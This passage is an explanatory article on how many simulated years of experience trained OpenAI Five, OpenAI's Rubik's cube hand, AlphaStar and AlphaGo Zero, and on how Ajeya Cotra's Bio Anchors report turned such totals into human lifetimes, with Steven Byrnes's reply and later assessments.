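# Years of simulated experience used to train OpenAI Five, the Rubik's cube hand, AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero

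## What a simulated year counts: the example of OpenAI Five

Between 2017 and 2019, the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind trained several systems by having them practise in games and simulators. The systems practised so much that people began quoting the amounts in years. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, had about 45,000 years of practice. A robot hand that OpenAI trained to handle a Rubik's cube had about 13,000, and each agent in AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, had up to 200. DeepMind counted the practice of AlphaGo Zero, its Go program, in games instead. Writers on the future of AI, above all Ajeya Cotra in a 2020 report known as "Bio Anchors", later used such totals as evidence of how much more experience machines need than people do.

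A simulated year is one year of time inside a game or simulator, added up across all the copies running in parallel, regardless of how much real time passes. OpenAI described the training of OpenAI Five in unusual detail, which makes it a good example of what such a figure includes.

### How the system practised

OpenAI Five learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system acts, receives rewards, and changes to earn more of them. The system is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each step of play, the network takes in a description of the game and outputs an action. After a stretch of play, the training program calculates which actions led to more reward than expected and adjusts the parameters to make such actions more likely. The network then plays with the new parameters, and the cycle repeats.

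In Dota 2, two teams of five fight until one destroys the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps, so a single reward for winning gives the training program very little feedback. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards for gold, damage to enemy buildings and other things that players generally agree are good.

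OpenAI Five generated its experience through self-play, which means playing against current or earlier copies of itself. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the newest network played both sides in 80% of games. In the other 20% it played an earlier version, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer used. The only human data in the system was a record of which items people usually buy, which OpenAI used to vary the heroes' purchases during training.

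Self-play of this kind starts from random behaviour. When OpenAI (2018) introduced the system in June of that year, it reported that the heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games, showed the outlines of normal play after several hours of training, and followed basic human strategies after several days. Those hours and days are real time. The system was then playing 180 years of Dota a day, or seven and a half years an hour.

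A rate like that requires running many games at once. The program averaged each update over a batch of one to three million steps, because any single stretch of play is a poor guide to which actions were good. One game at normal speed takes about a day and a half to produce a million steps. OpenAI ran copies of the game on between 80,000 and 172,800 processor cores. Each copy ran at about half normal speed, which let slightly more than twice as many copies fit on the same machines.

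### From steps to years

Training systems count steps, and the conversion to years is simple:

simulated years = steps × game seconds per step ÷ seconds in a year

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame. That makes 7.5 steps per second of game time, or about 237 million steps in a simulated year. When OpenAI (2019) announced the system's victory over the world champions, it put the total training at about 45,000 simulated years over ten months, an average of 250 years a day. That total is roughly ten trillion (10^13) steps.

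Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and abandoned changes. The daily average also implies 180 days of training, whereas ten months of uninterrupted training would give about 150 years a day.

The amount of experience is distinct from the amount of computation and the time training takes. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill, regardless of how much computation or time it uses. Computation is the amount of arithmetic performed, and for large training runs it is often measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. A larger network needs more arithmetic for every step, so computation can increase while the amount of experience stays the same.

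The same number of training rounds can take different amounts of clock time. Berner and colleagues usually let the machines playing games and the machines updating the network run without waiting for each other. They compared this with an arrangement in which the machines did wait. The usual arrangement reached a fixed level of skill nearly three times faster by the clock, though it needed about the same number of training rounds.

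The design of the rewards also affects how many years a system needs. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only winning and losing. The network still learned to beat a hand-written Dota program consistently, but it needed far more experience than the version with the extra rewards. In an earlier one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI had found that training on wins and losses alone was about ten times slower. OpenAI's staff had written into the rewards some of what a beginner would have to discover through play.

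### What the 45,000 years include

The total counts each game once, not once per player. For June 2018, The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) gave the rate as 900 years a day for all five bots, instead of 180. NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* (2018) explained that the larger number counts each AI player separately. Counted this way, the final total would be 225,000 years.

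This figure still covers only one side. In most of the games the newest network controlled all ten heroes, so counting both sides could double it. But it is reasonable to prefer the smaller number, because teammates in Dota share what they can see, and the five copies of the network on a team received nearly identical observations. Counting the copies separately includes each one's actions but adds little new information about the game.

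The 45,000 years also come from one long training run, during which the game changed. Between 30 June 2018 and 22 April 2019, OpenAI made over twenty major changes to the game, the network or both. It added items and heroes, moved to the publisher's new versions of Dota 2, and enlarged the network. Each time, it used a set of methods it called surgery to transfer the learned parameters to the new setup with as little loss of skill as possible. Some of the experience therefore came from games played under rules that no longer applied by the end of the run.

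The run's start date is also partly a convention. Berner and colleagues give 30 June 2018, but OpenAI (2018), reporting on a match that August, wrote that parameters in the network had been training since 9 June, across six revisions. The published figure for computation, about 770 petaflop/s-days up to the match with the world champions, excludes any training before the last restart from scratch, and Berner and colleagues advise taking it "with a large grain of salt". The figure covers only updating the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Playing the games and running the network to choose actions together cost about twice as much.

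### From defeat to victory

In August 2018, with about 10,000 years of experience, OpenAI Five lost two games to professionals at The International, the yearly Dota 2 championship. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. Six days earlier, OpenAI had removed a rule that gave every hero its own invulnerable courier. The system had built its aggressive style around that rule, but OpenAI did not think the change had caused the losses.

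On 13 April 2019, after 45,000 years of simulated experience, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. This version won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost the previous August, although those games used the then-current edition of Dota 2, which only the newer version had trained on.

Between the system that lost and the one that won, experience grew 4.5-fold and computation 8-fold. OpenAI credited the improvement to the extra computation and wrote that the only way left to add more was to train for longer. But the later paper's list of changes shows that the team also doubled the size of the network's memory layer on 26 August 2018, three days after OpenAI reported the second loss. This increased the parameters from about 44 million to 157 million, so every later step required more arithmetic, which is more than enough to explain why computation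 grew faster than experience. Because the winning system had a much larger network, the improvement can't be attributed to practice alone.

OpenAI Five won in a reduced version of the game. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and neither side could use items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy and carry, the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and where the courier went. The network also received about 16,000 numbers describing the game at every step, while a person has to look around the map and click through menus to get the same information. The 45,000 years of simulated experience therefore did not include learning to read a screen or choose which items to buy.

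Within those limits, OpenAI Five won 7,215 of the 7,257 games (99.4%) it played against the public from 18 to 21 April 2019. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams won a game. The system's wins include 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Without the abandoned games, its win rate is still 99.0%.

### Rerun

After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch, called Rerun, to find out how much time surgery had saved and whether the final code could reproduce the result without the changes made along the way. Rerun started on 18 May 2019 with random parameters, but it had the final version of the game, the full-sized network and a simplified schedule of settings based on what the team had learned. It trained for about two months and used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used. When OpenAI stopped the run, Rerun was winning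 over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving.

Berner and colleagues give no experience total for Rerun. If experience had scaled with computation, Rerun would have accumulated about 9,000 years. That estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI Five spent its first two months on the small network, which needed less computation per step, while Rerun used the full-size network from the start.

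The published settings allow a more direct estimate. Rerun went through about 56,000 versions of the parameters, with 32 updates per version and 983,040 steps per update, for a total of 1.8 × 10^12 steps, or a little over 7,000 years. But each step is one team's view of the game, so when the newest network plays both sides, an hour of Dota can supply two hours' worth of steps. Game time may therefore have been closer to 4,000 years.

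The hardware figures support the lower number. Rerun's games ran on 51,200 cores at half speed. If each core ran one game, which is a guess, that makes 70 years a day and about 3,900 years over the 55 days to 12 July, the end date that fits a run of two months. The same assumption gives 175 years a day for the 128,000 cores of June 2018, very close to the published 180, but at most 237 for OpenAI Five's later training, somewhat below the published average of 250. So the estimate is rough, and OpenAI may not have counted the 45,000 years in the same way throughout.

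On either count, Rerun became the stronger player with between a sixth and a twelfth of OpenAI Five's experience. OpenAI Five accumulated its 45,000 years while OpenAI was still building the system, and that figure greatly overstates the experience the finished method needed to reach the same level. Repeated surgery also seems to have limited OpenAI Five, since its skill levelled off below Rerun's.

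Rerun's smaller total depended on the longer run, which had supplied the code and settings. Even with these, Rerun's agents got worse in a feedback loop set off by the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops for anyone to pick up when its owner dies. OpenAI Five had encountered the item only after months of training and had no such problem. When OpenAI repeated the experiment with the item banned, the agents kept improving.

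## The other three systems on the same scale, and the trend since

### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI trained the Rubik's cube hand with the same code as OpenAI Five, and the two systems' totals include much the same things. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) gives the hand's total as roughly 13,000 years. This includes all the controller's simulated practice over several months, during which the team kept changing the simulator, the training settings and the network. When a new network design could not use the old parameters, OpenAI first trained the new network to copy the old one's behaviour, so that little skill was lost. The total therefore includes practice by more than one network. The controller acts about 12.5 times a second, so 13,000 years is roughly five trillion steps, half of OpenAI Five's total.

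Kociemba's algorithm, a standard program for solving Rubik's cubes, chose the moves. The robot hand's network learned only to carry them out, either by turning the top face or by flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the team had this working in simulation by July 2017, but a year later the real hand could still only rotate a plain block.

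No simulator reproduces a real hand's friction, elasticity and motor delays exactly, so a network that has mastered one simulation often fails on the robot. OpenAI addressed this with domain randomization, which gives each practice run its own values for properties such as friction and weight. In the cube project, a method called automatic domain randomization chose the ranges. Each property started at a single value. The program then repeatedly set one property to the edge of its range and measured how well the network performed. It widened the range if the average result was good enough and narrowed it if the result was too poor. By the end of training, the simulated cube could be from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres wide, and gravity could be from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8).

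This training uses a lot of experience because the simulations get harder each time the network improves, and the process has no natural end. The network also has to learn to adapt during a trial, since it is not given the cube's weight or slipperiness in advance. In simulated tests by Akkaya and colleagues, the first flip of a trial took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds.

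A year earlier, OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) had found that a network needed about three years of simulated experience to learn to turn a block in a simulation without randomization, and about 100 years to do equally well with full randomization. On the real hand, the network trained with randomization managed a median of 13 rotations in a row, and the one trained without it managed none.

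The cube took about 130 times as much experience as the block, and the hand was still unreliable. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at scrambles that take 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20% of attempts at the hardest scrambles, which take 26. These percentages come from ten trials of a single move sequence, using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway in two trials out of ten and never finished.

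### AlphaStar

DeepMind published two versions of AlphaStar in 2019, and the 200-year figure belongs to the earlier one. *AlphaStar* (2019) announced in January that the system had beaten the professional players TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. The system trained as a league, a population of agents that played one another, and each agent experienced "up to 200 years" of StarCraft over 14 days. That is a maximum for one agent, equal to about 10 million ten-minute games. DeepMind gave no total for the league. Multiplying 200 years by the league's roughly 600 agents would greatly overstate the total, because DeepMind added agents throughout the 14 days and froze older ones.

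The later version reached Grandmaster, the top rank on the game's public ladder, and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. It played all three of the game's races, where the January version had played one, and it had to move a camera around the map as people do. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe its training in detail but give no total in years. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, written partly in answer to the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, works one out from the technical details:

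- Each learner, the part of the system that updates one agent's network, processed about 50,000 steps a second. It used each piece of experience twice, which leaves 25,000 new steps.
- A step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average, so a learner took in about 9,200 seconds of play every second.
- Twelve learners ran for 44 days, or 3.8 million seconds.

Multiplied together, these give 4.2 × 10^11 seconds, or about 13,300 years.

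The inputs match the paper, which rounds the average step to 370 milliseconds. The halving is the least certain step. Vinyals and colleagues write that the system replayed its data twice, but they don't say whether the 50,000 steps include the repeats. If the repeats aren't included, the total doubles. The published figure of 16,000 simultaneous matches per learner allows a rough check. The essay's estimate implies that each match ran at a little under 60% of normal speed, and the doubled estimate implies about 115%. Both speeds are believable, so the reconstruction is accurate to within a factor of about two.

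The twelve learners shared the 13,300 years of practice and averaged about 1,100 years each, which is the figure comparable to January's 200. Only three of the twelve were main agents, the ones DeepMind tested against people. The other nine were there to expose weaknesses in the rest of the league, and the training program sometimes reset them to their starting point. But the main agents could not have improved in the same way without these opponents, so 13,300 years is the better estimate of what the whole method used.

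Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar learned to imitate people before it began reinforcement learning. It trained on 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes each. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much human data mattered in a smaller setup, limited to 10^10 steps, or about 117 years at the same average step length. The agent reached a rating of 1,540 with all its uses of human data and 149 without any. On this scale, a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" computer opponent scores 418. The recordings therefore seem to have saved far more than 18 years of self-play.

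### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's practice has no natural length in years, because a Go position does not change while a player thinks. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) instead reports the number of self-play games in two training runs, neither of which used human games. A three-day run produced 4.9 million games, and the resulting program beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A 40-day run with a larger network produced 29 million games, and the resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's strongest earlier program, by 89 to 11.

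Any conversion to years depends on an assumed pace of play. At one hour a game, the short run comes to about 560 years and the long run to about 3,300. Games between professionals can last much longer, and at four hours a game the long run would be over 13,000 years. The program itself took about 0.4 seconds a move, so at 200 moves a game the short run comes to only 12 years.

A count of games also leaves out the positions that AlphaGo Zero examined before each move. The program had the rules of Go built in and used them to try out 1,600 continuations per move. At 200 moves a game, that is about 1.6 trillion continuations in the shorter training run and nine trillion in the longer one. The latter is close to the number of steps in OpenAI Five's whole training.

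### The totals side by side

The table gives each total in simulated years. Where the sources allow, the total includes the experience of every network trained. The Go total is based on an assumed one hour per game.

| System and date | Reported figure | What it counts | Common basis | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run, 2017 | 4.9 million games | Self-play games | About 560 years | None | Beat the version that defeated Lee Sedol, 100–0 |
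| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run, 2017 | 29 million games | Self-play games | About 3,300 years | None | Beat AlphaGo Master, 89–11 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Up to 200 years | Most play by any one agent | Unknown for the league | Recorded games | Beat two professionals, 5–0 each |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | 45,000 years | Each game once, over a ten-month project | 45,000 years | Records of item purchases | Beat the world champions, 2–0 |
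| Rubik's cube hand, October 2019 | 13,000 years | All practice by the controller over several months | 13,000 years | None | 60% success, 20% on the hardest scrambles |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | None | Practice of all twelve learners (reconstructed) | About 13,300 years | 971,000 games | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

On this basis OpenAI Five still has the largest total, but its lead over AlphaStar shrinks from more than 200-fold to about threefold. That difference is hard to interpret because AlphaStar started from human play and OpenAI Five from random play.

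The table does not show a trend in how much experience machines need. It covers four different tasks over two years, and the totals rise and then fall. They show how much experience each laboratory used, which depended on how hard the task was, how fast the simulator ran and when the team decided to stop. OpenAI's two robot-hand projects went from 100 years to 13,000 in 14 months because the company moved from a block to a cube. Rerun, by contrast, matched and then passed OpenAI Five with a fraction of its experience. The totals do show that, in the late 2010s, reinforcement learning could reach or approach expert level on several hard tasks with hundreds to tens of thousands of years of practice.

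### How much experience the same result takes

Finding a trend requires comparing how much experience successive systems needed to reach the same result. The Atari games of the 1970s and 1980s are useful for this because researchers have used the same set of games and the same human scores for years.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the standard set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at 60 frames a second. The system trained separately on each game, and this figure is for the slowest one. Kapturowski and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x Faster*, beat the same benchmark with about 390 million frames, or two and a half months of play. They started from Agent57 and changed how it learned, so the two figures are unusually comparable.

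EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from far less experience. It uses model-based reinforcement learning, which means it learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead. It also revisits old experience as its model improves, to get more out of each frame. After 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, its average score over 26 games was 2.43 on a scale where random play is 0 and the human score is 1.

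The scores behind that average vary widely between games. As the LessWrong essay points out, EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. On nine of the others, people did better than every deep learning system in the comparison. EfficientZero V2 scored 112,000 against the human 36,000 in the fast-moving Crazy Climber, but 100 against nearly 70,000 in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore. Agent57 had to pass the human score on every game, including the ones where EfficientZero V2 does badly, so the two results don't show that the experience needed fell from 42 years to two hours.

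Florian Dorner measured the trend more systematically in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), using published training curves to find how many steps each algorithm needed to reach a given score. On Atari, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months. On simulated movement tasks, it doubled every 4 to 9 months for systems that learned from images and every 5 to 24 months for systems that received positions and speeds directly. Kapturowski and colleagues' 200-fold improvement amounts to a doubling about every four months, much faster than Dorner's range for Atari, but they started from a system built to pass a very demanding benchmark with little concern for how many frames it used.

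The comparison in robotics is rougher. *DeXtreme* (2022) repeated the block-turning task with a different hand and simulator. With manually chosen randomization, it used about 42 years of experience, and the real hand averaged between 10 and 15 rotations in a row over three sets of trials. OpenAI's 2018 hand, trained on about 100 years of experience, averaged 15 when it relied on cameras. This suggests that the experience needed fell by around half, though the change of hand could account for some of the drop.

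Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned a model of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, a little over three months, and then practised inside that model. Finding diamonds takes thousands of actions in the right order, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than one game in a hundred. According to the LessWrong essay, it did substantially better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. The 2,500 hours aren't comparable to the self-play totals, because they consist entirely of human play and leave out the practice inside the model.

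### Large totals since 2019

Some systems still train on enormous amounts of simulated experience, because producing it now takes much less hardware. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving system on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produced 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. OpenAI Five averaged about ten years of play per hour on tens of thousands of processor cores.

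*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives Gigaflow's training time as ten days. At 42 years an hour, that comes to about 10,000 years. The distance driven is consistent with this total, since it implies an average speed of 18 kilometres an hour, which is reasonable for city traffic. The total counts each car's time separately, though many cars share the same simulated streets. It would be smaller if it counted each simulated scene once, as OpenAI did with games of Dota.

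More simulated driving does not guarantee a better driver. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes systems that trained among copies of themselves for up to 10^11 steps. Longer training did not close the gap in collision rates between traffic made up of these copies and traffic that followed simple written rules. Gigaflow avoided much of this problem by giving its simulated drivers different rewards, so that they behaved differently. Scale may still matter, however. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on systems that borrowed ideas from Gigaflow, trained on a single map of Tartu, Estonia, and fell short of Gigaflow's performance. It lists scale, reward design and the limits on what a car can see among the main remaining challenges.

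The newest simulators are faster still. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, reached 2.8 million steps a second on eight graphics processors, compared with the 530,000 they list for Gigaflow. Their system also scored slightly higher on nuPlan, a standard test of simulated driving, with 94.2 points to Gigaflow's 93.8. At these speeds there is little reason to conserve experience, and their training program discards much of what it generates. It saves computation by skipping stretches of driving from which the network would learn little.

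## How Bio Anchors turned the figures into human lifetimes

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shared *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She meant AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and then when someone could afford it. She used six hypotheses, each based on a biological quantity such as the computing speed of the brain or the size of the genome, and weighted them by how plausible she found them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers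 were "very much in flux".

### The Lifetime Anchor

One of the six hypotheses, the Lifetime Anchor, is that training transformative AI takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, adjusted by a constant factor. Cotra assumed that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second and that a person reaches peak productivity after about a billion seconds, or 32 years:

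10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

By Cotra's estimate, training AlphaStar had already taken about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth as much. But she expected machines to need more computation than a brain, and she set her median at 1,000 times the anchor, or 10^27 FLOP. She gave four reasons:

- Many systems already train on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and Cotra doubted that transformative AI would need much less. Her examples were AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.
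- A larger network does more arithmetic for each second of experience, and it also needs more experience. Making the network ten times as costly to run therefore makes it about a hundred times as costly to train.
- The AI researcher Paul Christiano had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse in the energy they use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in what they cost to make. Cotra thought training a system was more like making something than running it.
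- Evolution may give babies a head start, for example in recognising faces or learning language. Engineers might need extra computation to give a machine the same start.

Christiano's comparison would justify a factor of 1,000 or more even without the data-hungry training runs, so the thousandfold adjustment does not rest on those runs alone. Cotra had no formula for combining the four reasons, and wrote that she chose the factor "somewhat arbitrarily". She also gave it a very wide spread, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude.

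### Checking the lifetimes

Cotra measured experience in subjective lifetimes, each a billion seconds at human speed. GPT-3, for example, trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading three tokens a second without a break would need 100 billion seconds, or 100 lifetimes, to read them all.

Elsewhere in the same document, Cotra gives the three totals in years. The table sets both versions beside the counts from the earlier sections.

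| System | Cotra, in lifetimes | Cotra, in years | Other counts, in years | Other counts, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 100 | 3,000 | None | None |
| OpenAI Five | 200 | 7,000 | 45,000 | About 1,400 |
| AlphaStar | 10,000 | 400,000 | Up to 200 for one agent in January 2019; about 13,300 for the later league | 6; about 420 |

Cotra's two versions agree after rounding, so she converted years into lifetimes correctly, but her figures in years differ from the other counts. Her total for OpenAI Five is less than a sixth of the one OpenAI published. Her total for AlphaStar is 30 times the reconstructed figure for the whole league and 2,000 times DeepMind's maximum for a single agent. By her figures, AlphaStar had more than 50 times as much experience as OpenAI Five, while by the other counts it had less than a third as much.

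Cotra links the AlphaStar and OpenAI Five figures to a separate spreadsheet and does not show the calculation in the text, so it is unclear how she arrived at them. Even counting the full 200 years for every agent in the league would give AlphaStar only 120,000 years. Her 7,000 years for OpenAI Five is close to the total that the published settings imply for Rerun, the agent OpenAI later trained from scratch. This may be a coincidence, since she does not mention Rerun. Still, 200 lifetimes is a reasonable estimate for the finished method, but much too low for the whole project.

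The errors make little difference to the thousandfold adjustment. Cotra did not average her three examples, but their geometric mean, which suits numbers that differ by factors of ten, is about 580 lifetimes. Using 1,400 for OpenAI Five and 420 for AlphaStar lowers it to about 390, and using the single-agent figure for AlphaStar lowers it to about 95. All three averages fit Cotra's claim that current systems need "orders of magnitude more data" than a person, and someone choosing a round number could have picked 1,000 based on any of them. The errors matter more to anyone who quotes the individual figures, especially the 10,000 lifetimes for AlphaStar.

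A system that needs many lifetimes of data also does not necessarily need many lifetimes of computation. AlphaStar went through hundreds of lifetimes of StarCraft on about a tenth of the computation that Cotra assigned to one human lifetime. OpenAI Five used even less, a published 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Both networks did thousands of times less arithmetic per second of experience than she estimated the brain does. Their need for data would raise the Lifetime Anchor a thousandfold only if a system that did as much arithmetic per second as a brain were similarly slow to learn. Cotra expected that it would be, because in her other estimates larger networks needed more data.

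### Lifetimes or careers

The choice of human unit changes the ratio more than most of these corrections do. In June 2018 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, compared the system's practice with the time it takes to become a professional player. He put that time at up to 20,000 hours and said that the system played "100 lifetimes of experience every single day", Clayton reported in *OpenAI bots played 180 years of Dota 2 a day*. By "lifetime" he therefore meant the practice needed to become a professional. At 20,000 hours per lifetime, the 180 years played each day equal about 80 lifetimes, and at 12,000 hours they equal about 130.

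On the same basis, OpenAI Five's 45,000 years come to between 20,000 and 33,000 careers, compared with 1,400 of Cotra's lifetimes. Each of her lifetimes is a billion seconds, including sleep, which is about 278,000 hours, or 14 careers of 20,000 hours. If only waking hours count, at two-thirds of the day, OpenAI Five had about 2,100 lifetimes of experience.

Whether a career or a lifetime is the better unit depends on the question. A career better measures how much practice at Dota a person needs, but it leaves out what the person learned before taking up the game, whereas OpenAI Five started with random parameters. A lifetime includes that earlier learning, but also much that is irrelevant to Dota. Cotra counted lifetimes for the Lifetime Anchor, which makes sense for a hypothesis about growing up. Where she gave the totals in years, however, she compared them with the few years that professional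 players train.

### Why Cotra gave the anchor little weight

Cotra gave the Lifetime Anchor a weight of only 5%, mainly because, if it were right, someone could probably have built transformative AI already. Even after the thousandfold adjustment, her wide probability distribution for this anchor implied a substantial chance that transformative AI would take less computation than AlphaStar's training, which had cost about $1 million. It also implied a large chance that a run costing between $30 million and $1 billion would be enough, and many companies could have paid for one.

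She therefore set the probability of needing less than 10^23 FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the hypothesis's total probability and moved its median from 10^27 to about 10^28 FLOP.

Cotra cited "substantial evidence" that machines need many more examples than people as a further reason to doubt the anchor, so she gave it less weight. The same evidence had led her to raise the anchor's median.

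The comparison with human lifetimes also supported some of Cotra's hypotheses that required more computation, where it probably mattered more. Cotra thought that transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do. The game totals showed that the standard training method was far slower, and she did not expect researchers to fix this by hand. She concluded that training would probably have to produce a network with its own, faster way of learning. To compare how well two such networks learn, training may have to run each one through months or years of experience, a length of time Cotra called the horizon. Her medium-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses had medians of about 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP, and she gave them a combined weight of 45%.

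This argument doesn't depend on the exact totals either. OpenAI Five played for far longer than the few years a professional trains, whether the total was 7,000 years or 45,000.

### Byrnes's reply

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Steven Byrnes (2021) questioned whether the amount of experience current systems need is relevant to the anchor. He considered the possibility that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is very different from today's neural networks and that researchers did not yet understand but eventually would. An algorithm that learned as the brain does should need about as much data as the brain does. The thousands of years of experience that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five needed would then be no reason to adjust the anchor upwards, because those systems used a different kind of algorithm.

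Byrnes also thought that the comparison with human technologies counted the same inefficiency twice. The figure of 10^15 FLOP a second is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's work, so it already includes the inefficiency of using a computer. For example, at the efficiency he assumed for existing chips, 10^15 FLOP a second would take about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying that by 1,000 because human artefacts are generally less efficient would give 200 megawatts, which makes no sense.

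Byrnes expected the right factor to be well below one, because engineers who understood the algorithm could program it directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. For instance, some circuits of neurons produce a repeating rhythm. A simulation might have to track 30 neurons and all their connections, while a programmer could produce the same rhythm with a sine function in one line of code. He thought it plausible, meaning a chance of more than about 25%, that training such a system would cost less than $10 million.

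He had a similar answer to Cotra's main objection. Companies could not have built the system already, because nobody knew the algorithm.

The reply is convincing if its assumptions hold, but Byrnes said he did not fully believe them. Cotra was estimating what training would take with the algorithms of 2020, so the experience of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five is relevant to that estimate. The charge of double counting also depends on the reply's assumptions. The estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second allows for the computation needed to run the brain's algorithm on a computer, but an algorithm people invent may learn less from each operation. Byrnes chose not to answer some of Cotra's reasons, and he left aside the head start that evolution may give babies. A brain-like algorithm without that head start might still need more than one lifetime of experience.

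### The anchor in 2026

Six years after the forecast, Alexander (2026) concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that its date of around 2050 was no longer plausible. He attributed the error mostly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for the same result. She had expected efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it grew by about 200%, roughly tripling every year. He thought the choice of anchors mattered much less, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized system with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. If so, the Lifetime Anchor and its thousandfold adjustment had almost no effect on Cotra's final dates.

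*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, rejects this defence on the grounds that averaging estimates helps when they are noisy measurements of the same thing, whereas Cotra's anchors were competing guesses about what to measure. If the method of producing the guesses is poor, averaging them only hides the problem. The reply also treats the computation needed for transformative AI as the hard part of the forecast, and the part that Cotra got seriously wrong. Its objection to relying on the cancellation is fair, because an average can land near a sensible value even when several of the numbers in it have little support.

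Training runs have come close to the Lifetime Anchor's first median of 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI systems, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10^27 FLOP would follow Grok 4's within about five months. Companies often keep these figures secret, so later estimates are based on hardware. One, in a discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, gives about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model known as Spud. It assumes around 200,000 to 300,000 chips, depending on the type, running for three months at 40% of their full speed.

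These raw totals understate progress on Cotra's scale, because her median of 10^27 FLOP assumed the algorithms of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, five years of progress would make Grok 4's training run equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, well past both of her medians. If efficiency grew 30% a year, the run would be equivalent to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, past her first median but short of the 10^28 she reached after cutting off the low end.

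Economic growth has not risen tenfold, so the system that the anchor's first median predicted has not appeared on schedule under either rate. This is only weak evidence against the anchor, because a median leaves a 50% chance that the true requirement is higher, and Cotra's distribution had a long tail of larger amounts. It is not evidence against Byrnes's version, which concerns an algorithm that these training runs did not use.

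## Do the totals show that machines learn less efficiently than people?

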